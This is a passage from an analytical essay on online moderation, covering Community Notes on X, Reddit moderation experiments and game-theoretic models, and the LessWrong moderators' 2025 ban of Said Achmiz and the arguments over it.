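*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) examined 437,396 notes from November 2022 to July 2024. X displayed 10.0% of them, and 30.2% of those later disappeared as more ratings came in. Laprevotte puts the share displayed at 9%. He also reconstructed the scores of about 530,000 notes that had passed every other check he tested but whose iₙ was too low. About a third of them would have passed if they had kept receiving ratings like the ones they already had. But ratings are a public good, and among those notes old enough for him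 to see their full history, 44% got no more ratings that counted after the first day.

Other notes fail because the camps disagree. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of the system's first four years, cites research which found that accurate notes are less likely to appear on more polarising subjects. The rule prevents one camp from imposing its view, but it also lets either camp block a correction by withholding support. Laprevotte cites simulations in which 5–20% of raters, acting together, could suppress helpful notes.

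Delay limits the effect of successful notes. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) cites a median of 18.1 hours between a post and the display of its note, while posts on average get half their reposts within 6.25 hours. For health-related posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median of 10.4 hours before anyone wrote a note and another 7.2 hours before raters reached a verdict.

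Studies that Laprevotte cites found that misleading posts got 45–62% fewer reposts once a note appeared. But about 80% of a post's engagement has usually happened by then, so halving the rest would reduce the total by only about 10%. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) measured the longest chain of reposts from each post and found that notes reduced its later growth by 39.9%, but its total length by only 4.5%.

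Writing more notes will not help much if too few people rate them. Since July 2025, X has let AI programs write notes, which volunteers rate in the usual way. In a field test that Arora and colleagues cite, raters preferred these notes to human ones on the same posts. *Fact-check?* (2026) counts about 877,000 notes written in the first nine months of 2026, averaging about 50 ratings each. That would be enough for many good notes if volunteers spread their ratings evenly, but some notes get plenty and others almost none, as on Slashdot.

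Two methods could get more from the same ratings. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note as soon as it matches or exceeds several of X's published notes on every measure of support. When he replayed 857,256 notes under this rule, it published an additional 35,945 notes, but those that X had also published appeared a median of only 0.9 hours earlier. Reusing notes could save more time where false claims recur. Arora and colleagues searched Bluesky, another social network, for 340 claims that notes on X had corrected, and found 140 of them. Nearly half of the matching Bluesky posts appeared after X's raters had approved a note, so a reused note could have accompanied them from the start.

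A note can correct readers' beliefs without changing how the person who wrote the post behaves. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared about 29,000 misleading posts that had received a visible note with a similar number whose notes never appeared. Users who had received a visible note did not later post detectably less misleading material than the others. Some may benefit, since the four-year review cites evidence that people often gain followers after a note appears on one of their posts, especially if they had few before.

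## Reddit: rules, removals and rapid growth

Reddit has votes, like Slashdot, but it also has moderators who can delete posts and ban the people who wrote them. The site is divided into separate communities called subreddits, and over 100,000 of them are active, according to *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues, 2024). Several moderators have let researchers run experiments in their communities or study their records, so the evidence about moderation is better for Reddit than for Usenet or Slashdot.

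### Volunteers, filters and reports

Volunteer members called moderators create and run each subreddit. They write their own rules in addition to the site-wide policy that Reddit's employees enforce. In r/relationshipadvice, for example, a post must give the age and gender of the people it is about, and in r/AskReddit every title must end with a question mark. For *The Internet's hidden rules* (2018), Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues examined 2.8 million comments that moderators of 100 top subreddits had removed over ten months. They found some norms that hold across Reddit, some shared by groups of subreddits, and some specific to a single subreddit. A newcomer who knows Reddit's general norms may therefore still break a local rule.

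Moderators can set up a program called AutoModerator to remove or flag posts that contain certain words or come from users with little karma. Members can report anything it misses. Flagged and reported posts go into a queue, where a moderator decides whether to remove each one.

Moderators remove only about one in ten antisocial comments, according to research cited in *Modeling the Modqueue* (Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, 2024), though some of the rest may not break any local rule. If a moderator catches one lapse in ten, the penalty in the earlier example with 100 members would have to be nearly ten times the effort a member saves by breaking the norm. Losing a comment is a much smaller penalty than that, so deterrence alone is unlikely to keep a subreddit civil.

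### Announcing the rules

The psychologist J. Nathan Matias tested whether just telling people the rules helps. *Preventing Harassment and Increasing Group Participation Through Social Norms* (Matias, 2019) reports his experiment in r/science, a subreddit with 13 million subscribers who discuss new research. Over 29 days in August and September 2016, a program randomly chose which of 2,190 discussions would have a message fixed at the top. The message, quoted in Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*, said that the subreddit's 1,200 moderators encouraged respectful discussion and would remove jokes, memes, abuse, medical advice and off-topic comments. The moderators arranged not to know which discussions had the message, so it could not influence how strictly they judged comments.

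Without the message, a first-time commenter had a 52.5% chance of complying with the rules, measured by whether moderators left the comment up. The message raised this chance by just over eight percentage points and increased the number of comments from newcomers by 70% on average.

Suppose newcomers would have posted 100 comments without the message, about 52 of them acceptable and 48 not. With the message they post 170, about 104 of them acceptable and 66 not. The number of acceptable comments doubles, but moderators also have about 40% more comments to remove. This calculation is rough because it combines two averages, but in the first analysis of the data, Matias (2016) likewise found that the message increased removals in ordinary discussions, by 36% across all commenters.

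The message could change newcomers' beliefs about how others would behave, but it changed no penalty, and moderators applied the same rules to both sets of discussions. The laboratory experiments found that most people cooperate more when they expect others to, and a newcomer can only guess what the others will do. A newcomer who read the message had reason to expect that most people there would be serious and polite. The increase in participation supports this explanation, because a message that worked only as a threat would probably have discouraged people from taking part.

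However, the message also mentioned removals and a large team of moderators, so some newcomers may have complied because they now thought a moderator would catch them. The experiment cannot separate the effect of beliefs about enforcement from that of beliefs about other members. Matias (2016) acknowledges in *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* that it also cannot show whether anyone behaved differently. The message may instead have attracted better-behaved people. In the example above, this would explain the whole effect if 73% of the 70 additional comments were acceptable.

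The first analysis also included 24 question-and-answer sessions with scientists, where posting the rules reduced comments from newcomers by about 65%. Matias had not expected this and could only suggest reasons. The message in these sessions was longer, gave other instructions and did not say how many moderators there were. It may have deterred people who wanted to ask something off topic, in which case the discussion may have improved.

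Messages about norms do not always work. In *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024) showed 4,081 people one of several messages as they entered an imitation social media feed. Some messages described what other people do, and others what people ought to do. None significantly changed how much people engaged with harmful posts. A message about a particular discussion, from moderators who remove comments, may be more convincing than a general appeal.

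### Guidance while people write

Reddit has also tried telling people about a rule when they are about to break it. A feature called Post Guidance checks posts against moderators' rules while users draft them. For instance, if a title in r/AskReddit lacks a question mark, the user sees a message and cannot submit the post until they add one.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, two of whom worked at Reddit, tested the feature in 33 subreddits in 2023. They randomly gave it to half of the 97,616 people who started writing a post and followed each person for 28 days.

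| | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Posts started | 85,421 | 80,593 |
| Posts submitted | 53,500 | 46,522 |
| Posts that stayed up | 23,268 | 24,527 |

People with guidance submitted 13% fewer posts, but more of their posts stayed up. AutoModerator removed 35% fewer of their contributions, and other members reported their posts 9% less often. Their posts also received 29% more comments and 36% more upvotes. This gain would probably shrink if everyone had the feature, because posts written with guidance were competing for attention with posts written without it.

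The feature did not significantly reduce the number of posts and comments that moderators removed manually. Among people who submitted at least one post, those with guidance had 18% more removals by moderators. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that some people reworded a forbidden post just enough to get it past the software. This comparison is less reliable than the others because guidance discouraged some people from submitting anything, and those who went ahead may have been more determined.

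Newcomers and experienced members benefited about equally, so the feature probably did more than teach beginners the rules. Regulars also forget formatting rules, or break them and hope nobody will notice. But the software in this test could check only for words and text patterns, so it could detect a missing question mark but not a breach of a rule such as "be kind".

### What a removal does to its author

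Moderators still have to remove what guidance and filters miss. Removing a comment spares other readers, but it is less clear whether the person who wrote it behaves better afterwards. Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2019), in *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy*, studied this question in ChangeMyView, a subreddit where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. It has a reputation for being unusually civil. When moderators remove a comment, they usually say publicly which rule it broke and how its author can appeal. A third removal within six months leads to a temporary ban. ChangeMyView therefore has penalties that start small and a simple way to settle disputes, both of which Ostrom found in successful communities and Usenet lacked.

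People often behave better after a removal, but they might have calmed down anyway. To separate the two effects, Srinivasan and colleagues used the delay before moderators acted, which was more than two hours in about 40% of cases. Some users kept commenting during the delay. The researchers compared each user's last comment before the removal with their first comment after it. They then matched that user with another whose rule-breaking comment had stayed up slightly longer, and measured how the second user's behaviour changed over the same period, while the comment was still up.

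Removing a comment made its author's next comment less likely to break the rules, both in the same discussion and in others. There was no convincing evidence that removal reduced swearing, raised the scores of later comments or made authors more persuasive. All three had improved in a simple comparison of comments before and after removal, so a moderator who relied on such a comparison could easily overestimate what removals achieve.

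The method covers only each person's next comment, so it leaves out people who stopped commenting. People whose comments moderators removed were somewhat more likely than others to leave ChangeMyView. The data cannot show how many of those who left would have become good contributors and how many would have caused more trouble.

Evidence about banning individuals is less clear. Srinivasan and colleagues cite a study of Wikipedia in which editors were more likely to break the rules after a temporary ban than before it, though the study did not establish that the ban was the cause. On Twitch, a live video site, spam in chat rose after moderators banned a spammer, but it rose much more when they did not ban the spammer.

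### How hostility spreads

Removing a comment may also affect people who would otherwise have read it. In an experiment with a simulated online discussion, Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues (2017, *Anyone Can Become a Troll*) found that participants were more likely to write hostile or disruptive comments if they were in a bad mood or had seen other people's hostile comments. The two together doubled the probability. In records from a large news site, mood and the surrounding discussion explained trolling better than a person's own history of trolling did.

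If ordinary people can behave like trolls, banning known trolls will not be enough. Suppose each hostile comment provokes r more on average. One hostile comment then leads to a total of 1/(1 − r), including itself, which is two if r is 0.5 and five if r is 0.8. If moderators remove half of the hostile comments before anybody reads them, r falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and the total falls from five to about 1.7.

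A discussion can deteriorate as it grows even if newcomers are no ruder than existing members. For example, if each reader of a hostile comment has a 1% chance of replying with another, a comment with 50 readers leads to an average of 0.5 more hostile comments. With over 100 readers, the average is more than one, and hostility keeps growing until people tire of it or leave.

A study of Facebook suggests that removals can interrupt this process. In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) examined 412 million comments scored by a program that hid or deleted those whose scores passed certain cut-offs. Comments just above and just below a cut-off are nearly alike, so later differences are probably due to the program's action. In threads of 20 or fewer comments, deleting a comment reduced later rule-breaking, even by people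 other than its author.

Hiding a comment had little effect. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2023) explain in a later version of the paper that readers could still see hidden comments if they changed their settings, whereas people whose comments were deleted received a warning and sometimes a further penalty. The warning may account for some of the difference, but it cannot directly explain why other people in the thread also behaved better.

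### Closing whole communities

Sometimes a whole community's norms are the problem. In 2015 Reddit closed several subreddits devoted to hatred of particular groups. Srinivasan and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues found that members of these subreddits who stayed active on Reddit reduced their use of hate speech by at least 80%. They had moved from subreddits where others approved of hate speech to ones where others did not, so the result fits the finding that people's behaviour depends on the comments around them.

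The figure does not cover members who left Reddit. Other research that Horta Ribeiro and colleagues review suggests that large bans make the groups they target less active and less able to recruit. But some of those who leave may form smaller and more radical communities elsewhere, so a ban can improve one site while making some of the people it removes more extreme.

### Communities that survived a surge

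In *Surviving an “Eternal September”*, Kiene, Monroy-Hernández and Hill (2016) studied NoSleep, a subreddit for horror fiction whose membership grew suddenly and massively and then kept growing. Participants told the researchers that the community had survived without major incident. By their account, it avoided the ruined discussions that people have often blamed on newcomers since Usenet's Eternal September.

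Bajpai and Chandrasekharan write that quick and consistent removals by NoSleep's active moderators were essential for teaching newcomers the norms. Members helped by reporting disruptive posts and voting them down, which participants found easy, according to Kiene and Hill's summary of the study. When a moderator removed a bad post, later newcomers could not copy it, whereas on Usenet such posts usually stayed up.

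In 2017, Lin and colleagues studied several subreddits that had grown suddenly. According to Kiene and Hill, in *Testing Our Theories About Surviving an “Eternal September”*, these communities appeared to keep their identities through strong moderation and voting. Voting alone might not have been enough because, as on Slashdot, too few people voted.

These studies refute the claim that rapid growth always ruins a discussion. They are weaker evidence that moderation saved these communities. People who had left NoSleep in disgust were less likely to be interviewed, and communities with strong moderators may have had other advantages. NoSleep also has an unusually clear purpose, so it is easy to tell whether a post belongs there.

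r/science had many moderators relative to its number of comments. The 2,190 discussions in Matias's experiment received 62,457 comments in 29 days, or fewer than two a day for each of the 1,200 moderators. A subreddit with 13 million subscribers can therefore have closer supervision than a small forum with one busy owner, if enough people volunteer to moderate it.

### A surge in the user–moderator game

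Griffin and colleagues' evolutionary game helps to explain why the share of moderators matters. In it, users and moderators meet at random, and strategies that do better become more common. Two users who cooperate get 1/2 each, and two who defect get 1/4 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets −1.

A user who meets a friendly moderator gains a/2 if she cooperates and loses a/2 if she defects. A user who meets a harsh moderator gains nothing if she cooperates and loses a if she defects. With either type of moderator, her payoff is higher by a if she cooperates than if she defects.

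Let n be the share of participants who are ordinary users, and x the share of those users who cooperate. Defecting gains a user 1/2 when she meets a cooperator and 5/4 when she meets a defector. Cooperation therefore spreads if

(1 − n)a > n(5/4 − 3x/4)

The left side is what she gains by cooperating when she meets moderators, and the right side is what she loses by cooperating when she meets other users. With one moderator in ten and a = 7, the condition holds if more than 17/27 of the users (about 63%) cooperate. Everyone eventually cooperates if the share starts above that threshold and defects if it starts below. Two forums with the same rules and moderators can therefore end up in opposite states because their first members behaved differently.

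If a is 12, cooperation spreads from almost any starting point. Griffin and colleagues describe a case that starts with 3% of users cooperating and nearly all moderators friendly. The moderators soon become harsh, the users begin to cooperate, and the moderators then become friendly again. They write that the harshness drives the users to cooperate, but this does not follow from their equations. Cooperating is better than defecting by the amount a, whether a user meets a friendly moderator or a harsh one, so cooperation would have spread just as quickly if the moderators had stayed friendly.

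The same condition can be applied to a surge of newcomers, although Griffin and colleagues did not do so. In this example, a forum has 100 moderators and 900 users who all cooperate, a = 7, and every newcomer starts by defecting. The table shows how many newcomers the forum can absorb before cooperation collapses.

| | All at once | Gradually |
|---|---|---|
| No new moderators | just under 200 | just under 500 |
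| One new moderator for every nine new users | about 529 | any number |

"Gradually" means that each group of newcomers learns to cooperate before the next one arrives. If growth is slow and the forum recruits enough moderators, size doesn't prevent cooperation in this model. But a sudden surge can destroy cooperation even if moderators keep pace, because too many people are defecting when the newcomers arrive. A forum that expects a surge could therefore limit how many people can join each week until it has trained more moderators.

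### When removing speech brings people in

Griffin and colleagues assumed that users stay whatever happens. In *Content Moderation and the Formation of Online Communities*, Dwork, Hays and colleagues (2023) instead modelled users who leave if too little of the content suits them but never change how they behave.

Content lies along a line, which might run from the political left to the right, or from easy chess problems to hard ones. Each person writes at one point on the line and likes whatever falls within some interval that includes that point. She gains 1 from each item she likes and loses b from each item she dislikes. The site may also filter what she sees, so that she sees only a fraction λ of the items she dislikes. If f is the share of other people's content that she likes, she stays when

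f ≥ λb/(1 + λb)

Without a filter, λ is 1. If a bad comment annoys her three times as much as a good one pleases her, she then stays only when at least 75% of the comments suit her. A filter that removes two-thirds of the comments she dislikes lowers that threshold to 50%.

A few unpleasant people can empty a forum in this model, because each person who leaves takes good comments with her. Suppose that 90 regulars and ten trolls each post one comment a day. The regulars like one another's comments but not the trolls'. The ten most demanding regulars leave if they like less than 90% of comments, the next ten leave below 89%, and the remaining groups of ten leave below 88%, 87%, 85%, 80%, 75%, 70% and 50%.

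At first, 89 of the 99 comments by other people (89.9%) suit each regular, and the most demanding ten regulars leave. The share then falls to 88.8%, and the next ten leave. Each departure makes the forum slightly worse for the remaining regulars, who keep leaving until only the trolls are left. If a moderator bans the ten trolls at the start, all 90 regulars stay. The ban also increases variety if the regulars hold a wide range of views, since readers would otherwise have found only the trolls' comments.

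This example is deliberately fragile, since nobody would leave if the most demanding regulars accepted 89% instead of 90%. Dwork and colleagues also show that a single troll who arrives first can keep everybody else away from a new site, because nothing on it suits them. A troll who joined an established forum of 1,000 people would have hardly any effect. Moderation therefore matters most in this model when a forum is new or some of its members are already close to leaving.

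The r/science experiment fits the idea that people join a discussion when they expect more of it to suit them, although the message it tested did not itself remove anything. Post Guidance improved posts, but its effects on how often people visited, voted or contributed were small and not statistically significant. Perhaps people are much more likely to notice a message about 1,200 moderators than a slight improvement in posts.

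Removing speech can also drive people away, including those the moderator meant to please. In another example from Dwork and colleagues, a site has four equally large political groups: far left, centre-left, centre-right and far right. The far left likes everything. Each of the other groups likes its own posts and those of the group immediately to its left, and people stay if they like at least a fifth of the posts. If the site bans the far left and the far right arrives first, neither centre group joins. If the site admits the far left, the centre-left joins because of it, the centre-right joins because of the centre-left, and everyone stays.

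Dwork and colleagues also compare the community a site gets by permitting only a certain range of speech with the largest group of people who could all be content together. If everyone requires at least 90% of posts to suit them, the best range is certain to keep at least 80% of that group. If everyone requires 60%, the guarantee falls to 20%, and at 50% or below there is no useful guarantee. The guarantee weakens as people become more tolerant because a tolerant group may have no core of members who like everything the group writes. A demanding group can be content together only if it has many such members, and they will stay whoever else joins within the permitted range.

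Better filtering doesn't always help either. Dwork and colleagues imagine a forum about a sports league, where a few fans care about only one team. These fans stay away without a filter because they see too little about their team. A filter brings them in, but they post only about that team, and people who wanted to discuss the whole league leave.

People who leave or are banned may also start a rival forum. In one of Dwork and colleagues' examples, a site bans a small group, which starts its own site with no restrictions. Members who like that group's posts, and dislike some of what remains on the old site, join it. Others who like those members' posts follow, and the old site loses nearly everyone. With a different mix of members, an established site can choose almost any rules without losing many people to a competitor. Moderators rarely know their members' tastes well enough to predict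 which will happen.

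## LessWrong: a moderator with wide discretion, and the case against

The writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009 as a forum about how to reason better. Its members value open argument, but its head moderator can ban anyone on his own judgement. In August 2025 he banned a prominent critic, Said Achmiz, whom the moderators had described as law-abiding. The two sides have since written tens of thousands of words explaining their positions. Much of their disagreement is about what the forum's norms should be, which is a different problem from getting people to follow them.

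### The argument for excluding people early

In "Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism" (2009), Yudkowsky argued that good online communities die mainly because they refuse to defend themselves. Intelligent discussion attracts knowledgeable people. Then someone arrives who posts a lot of foolish comments. If he is just articulate enough that the others feel obliged to correct him, he comes to dominate the conversation. When a second such person arrives and the two start talking to each other, some of the long-standing members leave, starting with those who have the highest standards and the best opportunities elsewhere. Each departure lowers the quality of what is left, as in Dwork and colleagues' model, in which trolls empty a forum.

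Yudkowsky gave two reasons why communities hesitate to exclude anyone. People with an academic background see censorship as a grave sin, forgetting that universities keep almost everybody out of their seminars. People also have an egalitarian instinct to stop any leader from becoming too powerful, so a moderator who acts can look like someone seizing power. Yudkowsky urged members to vote down poor comments without waiting to be certain, and bet that at least nine in ten of the comments they hesitated over really were poor.

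If he is right, voting down a doubtful comment is worthwhile as long as losing one good comment does less harm than keeping nine bad ones. A ban is riskier, because it also prevents all the good comments the person would have written.

The argument depends on moderators being able to recognise a fool and having no other motive for removing him. When a reader cited Yudkowsky's essay in reply to *Discourse Norms*, a LessWrong post about bullying by moderators, its author answered that Yudkowsky had seen communities fail because foolish chatter drowned out intelligent discussion, whereas the author had seen them fail because members voted for whoever agreed with them and moderators used their power to help their friends. Both were generalising from memory, and neither counted how often each kind of failure happens.

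Yudkowsky's answer to bad moderators was to leave, because he thought a community that really needs to question its moderators is probably not worth saving. Oliver Habryka, who now runs LessWrong, likewise writes in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* (2025) that he is comfortable governing with few checks because people can stop using the site. But people use a discussion site mainly because everybody else is already there, as Zack Davis, a long-standing member, points out in *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”* (2026). A writer with 1,000 readers on a forum and 100 on her own blog has reason to stay until bad moderation has destroyed 90% of what the forum is worth to her. The threat of leaving therefore restrains the moderators of a dominant forum much less than those of a forum with close rivals.

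### Three games and three jobs for a moderator

What a moderator should do also depends on why people are not keeping a norm. Suppose Ann and Ben each decide whether to keep the norm. In the tables below, Ann's payoff comes first.

The first game is the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as in the earlier examples of strangers who meet at random.

| | Ben keeps the norm | Ben breaks it |
|---|---|---|
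| Ann keeps the norm | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Ann breaks it | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Ann always gets 1 more by breaking the norm, so the moderator has to punish her, with an average penalty of more than 1.

The stag hunt is named after a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. The philosopher Brian Skyrms based a theory of social cooperation on the story. LessWrong's *Stag Hunt* defines the many-player version, in which hunting stag is worthwhile only if everyone else does it too, while hunting rabbit brings a small but guaranteed return.

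| | Ben keeps the norm | Ben doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Ann keeps the norm | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Ann doesn't | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here Ann wants to keep the norm if Ben will. She does better by keeping it if she thinks the chance that he will is above two-thirds. In a larger group she must be surer of each person, as in the repeated dilemmas described earlier. If the norm works only when all 100 members of a group keep it, she must be 99.6% sure of each of the others. The moderator's job is to reassure her, perhaps by announcing the norm where everyone can see it, as the moderators of r/science did. A penalty would also help, but mostly by convincing Ann that Ben will comply.

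Raymond Arnold, a LessWrong moderator, described what happens without this reassurance in *The Schelling Choice is “Rabbit”, not “Stag”* (2019). Somebody sees a problem that would disappear if everyone helped, so she starts work on it and urges others to join her. Few do, and some months later she feels exhausted and resentful. A Schelling choice, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, is the option people settle on when they cannot consult one another. Arnold argued that people in modern Western society should expect the Schelling choice to be the rabbit, and should get agreement before they start on a stag. Duncan Sabien, another LessWrong writer, applied the idea to the forum in "Speaking of Stag Hunts" (2021) and called for a joint effort to raise its standards of discussion.

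Not every demanding norm is a stag hunt, though. One person who checks claims does some good even if nobody else does, and a second adds more. Neither needs to wait for others to join, and someone who says otherwise may be making an excuse.

In the third game, people want to share a norm but disagree about which one. Economists call it the battle of the sexes, after a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different activities. For example, Ann might prefer blunt discussion and Ben gentle discussion.

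| | Ben is blunt | Ben is gentle |
|---|---|---|
| Ann is blunt | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ann is gentle | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

If neither reliably gives way, there is an equilibrium in which each follows their favourite norm two-thirds of the time. They then clash in five cases out of nine, and each gets an average of only 2/3. If a moderator chooses one norm for both, even the person who dislikes the choice gets 1. Once she has chosen, neither gains by departing from the norm alone, so she hardly needs to punish anyone. That changes if one of them dislikes the chosen norm so much that they would rather go on fighting.

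The third game is easy to mistake for the first, because someone following a different norm looks just like someone breaking the local one. Arnold seems to have recognised this in a 2023 ruling, which Habryka reprints, about a quarrel between Sabien and Achmiz, who were among the users who drew the most complaints. He wrote that both generally obeyed explicit instructions, but each was trying to be a good citizen "in another country" that the moderators did not want LessWrong to become.

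### Demon threads and the archipelago

Quarrels like this can grow even when everybody means well. In a 2018 essay, Arnold used the term "demon threads" for sprawling, frustrating arguments that draw people in whether or not the subject is important. They are often about what the group's norms should be or who deserves respect, so participants fear that other readers will take their silence as agreement.

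Suppose a reply takes 20 minutes to write, and each of two people would rather lose 30 minutes than leave the other's last comment unanswered. Another reply always seems worthwhile to both, so after ten replies each, they have both spent 200 minutes trying to avoid a loss they valued at 30 minutes. This can happen even if neither is angry or dishonest. A moderator who closes the thread helps both, because they can stop at the same time without either seeming to concede.

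Discussions of moderation are especially prone to this. LessWrong's index of posts on the subject, *Moderation (topic)*, shows 74 comments on "Demon Threads" and 560 on the moderators' notes about the quarrel between Achmiz and Sabien. Habryka puts those 560 comments at about 64,000 words and lists three other disputes involving Achmiz that total about 128,000.

Arnold also promoted what he called a public archipelago, where people who want different norms can share a site because each author sets the rules for discussion of his or her own posts. Davis explains that since 2018, authors with at least 50 karma have been able to ban people from commenting on their personal blog posts, and those with at least 2,000 can do the same on their front-page posts. In the battle of the sexes, this amounts to taking turns. Ann gets 2 under her own posts and 1 under Ben's, and Ben gets the reverse, so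 each averages 1.5.

This can fail readers, who want to know whether a post is wrong, because the author has the strongest motive to keep them from finding out. It would work well if only the author and the commenters cared what happened under a post. In 2023, Arnold proposed an exception that would let everyone comment on posts that tried to change the norms of the whole site. The proposal came after Sabien had published an essay that Arnold considered a thinly veiled attack on Achmiz, who could not comment on it.

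### Habryka's case for the ban

Achmiz had been commenting on LessWrong since 2010 and helped to build GreaterWrong, an alternative website for reading it. He often asked authors to define a term or give an example, and he persisted if the answer did not satisfy him. Moderators first warned him about his manner around 2017. In 2023 they limited him to three comments per post per week for three months. Habryka estimates that he spent around 100 hours almost every year trying to change how Achmiz commented, before giving up and banning him for three years.

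Habryka accepted that Achmiz did some good. He feared that people on a forum might only praise one another, as on the professional network LinkedIn, or only sneer. Achmiz helped to prevent the first but, in Habryka's view, pushed the forum towards the second.

His main argument starts from a guess that answering a critical comment well enough to satisfy readers takes about five times as long as writing the comment. At that rate, a critic who spends an hour a day asking questions creates five hours of work for authors, however good their posts are. The critic can stop at any time, but an author who stops replying may seem to have no answer. Habryka compares this to a denial-of-service attack, in which somebody disables a website by flooding it with requests.

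The ratio alone does not show that the questions do harm. If a question takes ten minutes to ask and fifty to answer, but the answer is worth a minute of time to each of 200 readers, the question is well worth asking. Whether the questions do harm overall depends on how often they produce such answers. Habryka makes this point in the guidelines he drew from the case, where he warns people who ask many questions with "a low average hit-rate" that they are probably doing more harm than good.

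Habryka also thinks that votes mislead authors. Many people vote on the first comment in a thread, but he believes that by about the third level of replies, only the moderators and a few very active members with a strong interest in Achmiz still vote. Those members' votes carry extra weight, so an author may see her replies voted down and conclude that the whole site is against her. This is plausible, since Slashdot's moderators also neglected replies, but Habryka admits that he does not look at voting data and is not confident about it.

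The length of the ban also reflects Habryka's view that offences that are hard to catch need harsher penalties. He thought that Achmiz's comments often implied contempt that Achmiz could deny if anybody objected. The case for harsher penalties follows from the deterrence condition. If moderators catch one veiled insult in twenty, the penalty must exceed 20 times what the offender gains from each insult.

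But an insult is hard to prove when it looks like an honest question, so moderators who try to punish veiled insults will also punish some honest questions. If they penalise 5% of veiled insults and 4% of honest questions, avoiding insults lowers a member's risk by only one percentage point, so the penalty must exceed 100 times what the member gains from an insult to deter it. If the two rates are equal, no penalty will deter insults, and the main effect is that everybody asks fewer questions.

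Deterrence may also be the wrong model for this case. According to Arnold's summary of earlier talks, Achmiz refused to change his general style but offered to stop specific kinds of commenting if the moderators gave him specific rules. Even after the ban, Habryka trusted him to stay away without a technical barrier. The moderators' problem was that they could not write a rule that described exactly what they objected to.

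Habryka argued that authors could not simply ignore Achmiz, because many would not know they were allowed to. In 2020 Achmiz had written that an author who did not answer a simple request for clarification "should be interpreted as ignorant". Moderators replied that authors had no general obligation to answer, but most people never saw that exchange. Each new author who received such a question faced the same pressure, and most readers who voted on the question did not know the history either.

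The moderators had encouraged authors to ban Achmiz from their own posts. According to Habryka, Achmiz responded that anyone who did so must be acting in bad faith and deserved censure. The temporary limit on his comments improved matters for a few months, but then he did it again. Habryka considered putting a permanent warning on Achmiz's profile but decided it would be cruel and prolong the hostility. A ban from the whole site would also remove his votes.

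Habryka decided the case himself rather than appoint a panel. He thought that panel members would lack the time and the personal stake to judge well, and that institutions often use committees to make their decisions harder to attack. He promised to wait several days before banning any established member, to publish dissent from his own team and to let the accused reply. Anyone who still objected could leave, or try to persuade Yudkowsky or the board of Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the site, to replace him.

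### Davis's reply

Davis, a friend of Achmiz, published an 18,000-word reply in May 2026. He argues that the forum exists to provide criticism. Habryka had praised LessWrong as a place that forces people to get their arguments together. Davis writes that it can do that only if commenters point out whatever is wrong with a post, including things the author considers minor. He says posting can be unrewarding because authors have to earn approval.

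He therefore considers the effort ratio irrelevant. Checking an idea is usually easier than producing one, so good questions often take longer to answer than to ask. An author who wants to know the truth gains from a question that exposes a mistake, and readers can vote down a stupid question. Thorough answers also tend to earn more votes than the questions that prompted them, which rewards authors for the extra work.

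This reply depends on readers being able to tell which questions deserve an answer and on enough of them voting, but Habryka complains that too few people vote deep in a thread. Davis's argument is stronger for a first question, which many people see, than for the tenth exchange. Arnold made a similar distinction in 2023, writing that Achmiz's first couple of comments were usually worthwhile and that the harm came from protracted discussions.

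Davis also argues that Habryka misdescribed the evidence. One of Habryka's examples was a 2018 comment by Achmiz on Benjamin Hoffman's post about teaching. Achmiz quoted two passages side by side. One criticised schools for teaching things unconnected with ordinary life, and the other praised the skills used in stories about time travel and Robinson Crusoe. He added only "Hm." Habryka read this as implying that Hoffman had broken a norm and deserved punishment. Davis thinks it made a relevant point, that fiction is a poor guide to practical skills. A commenter on Davis's reply suggested that Achmiz could have made the same point without contempt by explaining the apparent contradiction and asking what he had missed.

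Habryka had also written that, as far as he could tell, Achmiz refused to do much mental work in the rest of that discussion. Davis found that Achmiz had contributed a 750-word comment there, which Habryka had called "a great comment" at the time, so the record supports Davis on this point.

Whether Achmiz drove authors away is harder to judge. In June 2025 Habryka named several writers whom he thought Achmiz had discouraged, and said there were dozens more. Davis checked two of them. The blogger Scott Alexander said he had no direct opinion of Achmiz and could not remember any personal experience of him. Jacob Falkovich had written in 2018 that his impression of Achmiz was negative at first but became positive once he learned that Achmiz was disagreeable on purpose. Habryka replied that he and Alexander had discussed Achmiz in about 2019, and that Falkovich's case was complicated. Alexander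 later said he did not remember the conversation but basically trusted Habryka.

Davis concludes that nobody should rely on the dozens of unnamed people Habryka cites. But he acknowledges that Sabien had withheld a post because of Achmiz, that another prolific author, Elizabeth van Nostrand, thought it would be good if Achmiz left, and that several others found Achmiz unpleasant. People who gave up on the site are less likely to appear in a search of its comments, so the true number could be larger than either man can show. Habryka says he would have made the same decision if no prominent author had complained, because he had seen enough of the comments himself. Davis replies that if the comments were as harmful as Habryka thinks, we would expect prominent authors to have complained, so the quality of those reports still matters.

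On the supposed obligation to answer, Davis points out that Achmiz clarified the same day in 2020 that he wanted somebody to answer the question, but not necessarily the author. In 2023 Achmiz told people to downvote and ignore any comment they thought unproductive, including his own. He still believed that simple requests for definitions and examples were productive, so an author who ignored one could expect him to think less of her.

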